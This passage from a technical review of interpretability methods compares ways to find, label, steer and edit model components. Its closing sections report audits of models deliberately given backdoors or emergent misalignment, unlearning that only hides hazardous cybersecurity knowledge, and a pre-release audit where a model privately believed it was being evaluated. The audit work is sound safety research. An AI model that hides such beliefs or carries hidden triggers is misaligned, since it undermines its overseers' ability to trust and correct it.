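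The objection also applies to parameter decomposition, even though it works with weights. A piece that only copies a signal to where a later layer can use it should still have an importance of 1, because the output needs the copy. In the "princess" sentence, for example, the pieces that carry gender forward seem to belong to the model's general habit of attending to the previous token. It is correct to include them if the question is what the output depended on, but wrong to conclude that the model's knowledge of gender is stored there. An attribution graph reduces this risk by showing what feeds each piece, which a ranked list doesn't show.

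### Controls for a convincing test

The most basic control is a random set of parts that matches the circuit in both number and type. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks make up about 4% of the parts that Li and Subramani considered, but up to 41% of a circuit. A random set that ignored type would consist almost entirely of attention heads, each much smaller than an MLP block. Removing that set would probably do less damage than removing a matched one, which would make the circuit look more necessary than it is.

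Outperforming random parts shows that a method has found something, but to justify weighting by effect, the chosen parts must also outperform parts ranked by raw activation. Shu and colleagues made this comparison for dictionary features, and Melander and colleagues compared their contribution modes with activation modes. The reconstruction results for VPD lack such a comparison. An easy test would be to keep the same number of subcomponents at each position, but choose them by activation, and check whether the loss is higher than the 2.94 that Bushnaq and colleagues got by keeping those with $g>0$. If the two losses were close, choosing subcomponents by causal importance would have little advantage over choosing them by activation.

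The weighting should be tested on inputs that weren't used to produce it. Li and Subramani found their circuits on 1,000 examples per task and measured accuracy on 200 others. MIB's private test set for the indirect object task also uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data, so a circuit that depends on particular names should fail. Learned importance values should also be tested with masks that weren't used in training, since training can fit the values to the masks it uses.

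Finally, the result should hold for more than one baseline. Li and Subramani repeated their tests with average activations instead of zeros. The accuracy drops under the two baselines correlated at 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for neuron circuits. The baseline made a bigger difference in MIB. Attribution patching did slightly better on the planted circuit with averages than with matched inputs (0.78 against 0.73), but its CMD for GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task was much worse with averages (0.29 against 0.03). Mueller and colleagues note that matched inputs have an advantage because the benchmark uses them to test the circuits.

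Removing weights still uses a baseline for activations, though Bushnaq and colleagues argue that it avoids the need to choose one. Deleting the piece $U_cV_c^\top$ has the same effect on its matrix's output as setting the piece's activation to zero, so zero is the baseline, and partial masks only test values between zero and the actual activation. The choice of baseline could matter for a piece like 3.attn.o:806, which the team describes as a kind of bias. If its activation is nearly constant, removing it does severe damage, but replacing it with its average might change almost nothing.

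## Testing whether the explanations can be understood and used

The tests described so far check whether a set of parts accounts for a network's output, which it can do even if nobody can say what each part does. The pruned graph for closing the bracket in "< u , v" includes the part 1.attn.o:362. Bushnaq and colleagues saw that it is active over short stretches of text, apparently from an opening delimiter to a closing one, but couldn't work out which delimiters. Other parts are easy to describe even where they do nothing, such as the linking-verb part 1.attn.q:308 in "the challenge is enormous".

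Whether an explanation is useful is a separate question from whether it can be understood. A clear description of a part may not help someone edit the model, and engineers can train a small add-on that reliably changes a model's behaviour without understanding any of the numbers in it.

### Intruder detection

Intruder detection tests whether the inputs that activate a part have something recognisable in common. A judge, usually another language model, sees several passages that activate the part and one intruder that doesn't, and tries to pick out the intruder. With five passages, guessing succeeds 20% of the time. If the judge recognises the pattern in a share $q$ of the trials and guesses in the rest, the expected score is

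$$q + \frac{1-q}{5},$$

so a score of 60% means that the judge recognised the pattern about half of the time.

For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues chose the passages by causal importance instead of activation. The pieces scored much better when the team ignored importance values below 0.1. With this cutoff, the pieces scored about as well as features from transcoders trained in the usual way, and better than features from transcoders trained on the model's final output.

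The team argues that small values of $g$ are mostly noise. Keeping only pieces with $g$ above 0.1 gives a loss of 2.95, compared with 2.94 for all pieces with $g$ above 0. The cutoff doesn't seem to give VPD an unfair advantage, because the transcoders in the comparison discard all but their largest activations.

This result comes from the 67-million-parameter model. VPD scored close to chance in two of the three larger models that Cao and colleagues tested.

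Intruder detection also doesn't measure what a subcomponent does. A subcomponent that matters on dates would get the same score whether it made the model more or less likely to predict a year.

### Scoring a label

Bushnaq and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro up to 30 passages for each of VPD's pieces and asked it to describe the pattern in an eight-word label. The passages showed the piece's activation and importance at each token where the piece mattered. The researchers told Gemini to rely mainly on importance and to treat tokens with high activation but low importance as background.

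The prompt also listed the tokens that the model tended to predict where the piece was important. These predictions are a clue to the piece's effect but don't measure it. If a piece matters on "New" and the model predicts "York" there, the piece may promote "York" or suppress a competing word.

A common way to score a label is to have a second model read it and predict the part's activation at every token of new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4. A prediction of 0, 0, 10, 0 and 5 scores a perfect 1, because correlation ignores scale. A prediction of 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, which misses the weaker response, scores 0.875.

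*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used such scores to improve labels. Its AI agents draft a broad description of a neuron from its top-activating passages, split that description into separate concepts, and rewrite the description of each concept several times, checking the score after every attempt. The table gives the range of average scores over four layers of each model.

| Model | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting | Concepts per neuron |
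|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 | 4.5–5.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 | 2.3–2.4 |

Rewriting helped in every layer, but the labels still leave a lot unexplained. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variance in a neuron's activations.

The number of concepts per neuron seems to conflict with Tigges and colleagues' finding that most neurons have one dominant function. But Tigges and colleagues studied a different model and grouped activations by their connections in the network, whereas Liu and colleagues grouped descriptions by meaning. Under the second method, the "John" neuron described earlier would have two concepts.

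### What activation scores miss

A score based on predicting activations can't depend on what a neuron does to the output. Setting a neuron's output vector $w_u$ to zero would leave the neuron's activations on any text unchanged, because the vector only affects later layers. The neuron's label would therefore keep the same score, even though the neuron no longer affected the output.

The simulation test on Qwen neurons described earlier would detect this change, because it removes a neuron and measures how much of the resulting damage the predicted activations can repair. With $w_u$ at zero, removing the neuron would do no damage. But even this test doesn't require the label to describe the neuron's effect. For the "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap studied, a label that listed the right contexts could predict the activations perfectly and repair all the damage without mentioning the name.

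Labels can score well even if the network is untrained. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on versions of the Pythia language models with random parameters. In many settings, the features' labels scored about as well as those from the trained models. One likely reason is that a random network still preserves information about its input tokens, so some features respond to a single word and are easy to describe. Labels for these features describe the text accurately, but they don't describe anything the network has learned.

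The finding makes a random network a useful control. If a method's labels score no better on the trained network than on the random one, the scores are not evidence that the method has found learned computations. Labels for a trained model may still be useful, since the finding concerns average scores for dictionary features.

### Descriptions based on outputs

Researchers can also write the description from a part's effects. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two ways in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. One applies the model's final matrix to the feature's direction and lists the highest-scoring tokens. The other amplifies the feature while the model runs and lists the tokens whose scores rise most. Another language model then summarises the list.

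They tested the descriptions on both inputs and outputs. In the input test, a language model wrote some passages that fitted a description and some that didn't, and the description passed if the feature responded more strongly to those that fitted. In the output test, a judge read texts that the model being studied had written with different features amplified, and had to pick the one that matched the description.

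Descriptions based on a feature's outputs captured its effects better than descriptions based on the passages that activated it most. Combining the two kinds of evidence gave the best results on both tests. Using the output lists, the team also found inputs that activated some features previously thought to be dead.

These results support describing a part by both its causes and its effects. However, the output test can amplify a feature well beyond its normal range, so it shows what the feature can make the model write, which may differ from the feature's effect on ordinary text.

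### Choosing features for steering

For steering, a feature's effect on the output matters more than what activates it. As described earlier, Arad and colleagues kept the same dictionary but discarded features with low output scores, which nearly doubled a Gemma 2 model's steering score in one layer. They conclude that this selection makes dictionary features competitive with supervised methods, which learn a direction from labelled examples.

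Few features have both high input scores and high output scores, so selecting by input score would favour the wrong features for steering. A preliminary post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) similarly reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it can change the model's behaviour.

Steering with a well-chosen feature may not be the best way to change what a model writes. In the original tests on AxBench, the steering benchmark that Arad and colleagues used, giving the model instructions in the prompt worked better than any method of altering its activations.

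### Editing the emoticon piece

Steering alters activations during a run, whereas editing the weights changes the model permanently. Bushnaq and colleagues tried editing the weights of their small model to make it complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They couldn't simply make the model predict "o" after every colon, because most colons aren't part of emoticons.

They found six pieces in layer 2's MLP output matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon but respond weakly or not at all to the same character elsewhere. They chose one, 2.mlp.down:2359, kept the direction $V$ that it reads, and replaced the direction $U$ that it writes:

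$$U_{\text{new}} = -\alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|}.$$

Here $u_o$ is the direction in the model's final matrix that raises the logit of "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is needed because this piece's dot product $V\cdot\varphi$ is negative on emoticons. If the dot product is $-4$ and $\alpha$ is 3, the edited piece adds a vector of length 12 in the direction $u_o$.

For comparison, the team trained adapters with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small matrix that is added to them. They used either 10 or 947 examples, each consisting of an emoticon's first character and the 20 tokens on either side. The training rewarded predicting "o" after that character and penalised changes to the predictions on the other tokens.

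The team measured each method's side effects at a given probability of "o" as the KL divergence from the original model, both on the 20 tokens around each emoticon and on text in general.

| Compared with the manual edit | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects on text in general |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on 10 examples | Smaller | Larger |
| Adapter trained on 947 examples | Smaller | Smaller |

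The manual edit had an advantage only when training examples were scarce, and only on text unlike those examples. Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked this case because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to emoticons. They also used the first editing method they tried. Some of the side effects may arise in the layer after the edited one.

Another weakness of the comparison is that it relies on the edited piece to identify emoticons. The team trained the adapters on examples from tokens where the piece was important, and measured success on tokens where it was active. If the piece misses some emoticons, the test wouldn't count the failure to change them. The manual edit also depended on data, because the decomposition used 13 billion tokens, though researchers can reuse it for other edits.

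The result shows that someone can use an interpretable subcomponent to make a predictable change by hand, but not that this is better than ordinary training when labelled examples are available.

### Removing German with one number

*exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a follow-up from Goodfire, used the same model and decomposition to remove the model's ability to predict German. The goal was to raise the loss on German text to about 10.83, the loss of a model that gives all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability, while raising the loss on English by less than 0.1.

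The first attempt rescaled 16 pieces chosen for their link to German. Most of their labels were about foreign languages in general, and only the label for the value piece 3.attn.v:513 was about German alone. The next attempt trained a single number, that piece's mask. In the better of the two solutions found, the mask became negative, which reverses the piece's effect.

This solution reached the target with about four tokens of German training text, while LoRA adapters attached to all 24 decomposed matrices needed 32. The 16-piece version also did well with very little German text, but the adapters did better than it as the amount increased.

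The training objective mistakenly protected only English, and both the adapters and the 16-piece version often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian. Changing the single piece left French and Spanish almost untouched. An adapter limited to the same value matrix still damaged them, so editing the right matrix can't be the only reason the single-piece change spared them.

The single-piece edit did damage the model's Italian, and a closer look at the passages where the piece is active suggested that it wasn't purely about German. The edit had revealed that the label was incomplete. Editing can therefore test a label in a way that predicting activations can't, because a wrong or incomplete label leads to unexpected changes in behaviour.

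The small amount of German text is less impressive than it seems, because the decomposition and its labels had already used plenty of German. The post concedes that this makes the comparison "cheating" in a sense. Someone training an adapter could also protect French and Spanish by including them in the objective, but the labelled piece had the advantage of giving some protection against a problem nobody had thought to specify.

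Neither experiment compares choosing the piece by causal importance with choosing it by activation. A piece devoted to German or emoticons might have been just as easy to find from its activations. If so, the edits support the decomposition more than the weighting.

### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

In the second part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for AI safety without further training or labelled data. Either an AI agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, using top-activating passages, automatic descriptions and the J-lens, which estimates the tokens that a neuron's output promotes.

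The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better than the neurons. The neurons are therefore most useful as detectors when nobody has collected labelled examples of the harm.

Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered the model about as well as methods that require training.

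A detector only needs to activate on the right text, even if this doesn't affect the output, while a steering vector only needs to have the right effect, regardless of what normally activates the neuron. Selecting neurons by both properties is reasonable for a general tool, but it makes it harder to tell how much the information about effects helped with detection.

### Auditing finetuned models

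An auditor tries to find out whether a model has hidden behaviours, often without knowing what they are. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original model. They used models that researchers had deliberately given a known problem:

- **Backdoors.** A particular trigger in the prompt sets off behaviour that is otherwise absent.
- **Emergent misalignment.** Training on a narrow set of bad examples makes the model misbehave much more widely.
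- **Subliminal learning.** A model picks up a trait from another model's outputs, even though the outputs seem unrelated to the trait.

The neurons helped an auditor find these hidden behaviours, and the comparison led to auditing methods based on the weights. Shone and Dunlap conclude that finetuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining. If so, an auditor can interpret a change by looking at what the affected neurons did before finetuning.

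They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. A model can fail a test of such knowledge because the knowledge is gone or because something stops the model from using it. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge, and the neurons helped show how. Activations alone might not distinguish the two cases, because a neuron that blocks an answer can be as active as one that supplies it, even though their contributions differ.

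### When activations or probes are enough

Weighting by effect has helped most clearly when the aim was to change a model's behaviour, as in choosing features for steering or, in the SHIFT experiment, finding the features that made a classifier rely on gender. A feature that is active but has no effect would be useless for either task.

Detection only requires finding out whether some information is present, so it needs no estimate of causal effects. If labelled examples exist, a sensible first choice is a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. In AxBench's original tests, even the difference between the average activations on text with and without a concept detected that concept better than dictionary features did. A probe can't show whether the model uses the information it detects.

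Both approaches have worked for audits. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations, regardless of their effect on the output.

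Auditing agents with access to these descriptions did better than the baselines at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and could succeed even without the model's training data. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions also revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The team supported these findings with independent methods.

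Raw activations may be better for finding a model's unspoken beliefs. An auditor may not know which output a belief affects, or the belief may not have affected the current output at all, so a filter based on that output could remove the evidence. Comparing a finetuned model's activations with the original model's can also reveal what the finetuning was about, even on unrelated text.

An auditor who has found something suspicious still has to test whether it influences the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, checked some of their findings by changing the prompt. Estimates of causal effect are useful at this stage, when the auditor has a specific behaviour to measure.
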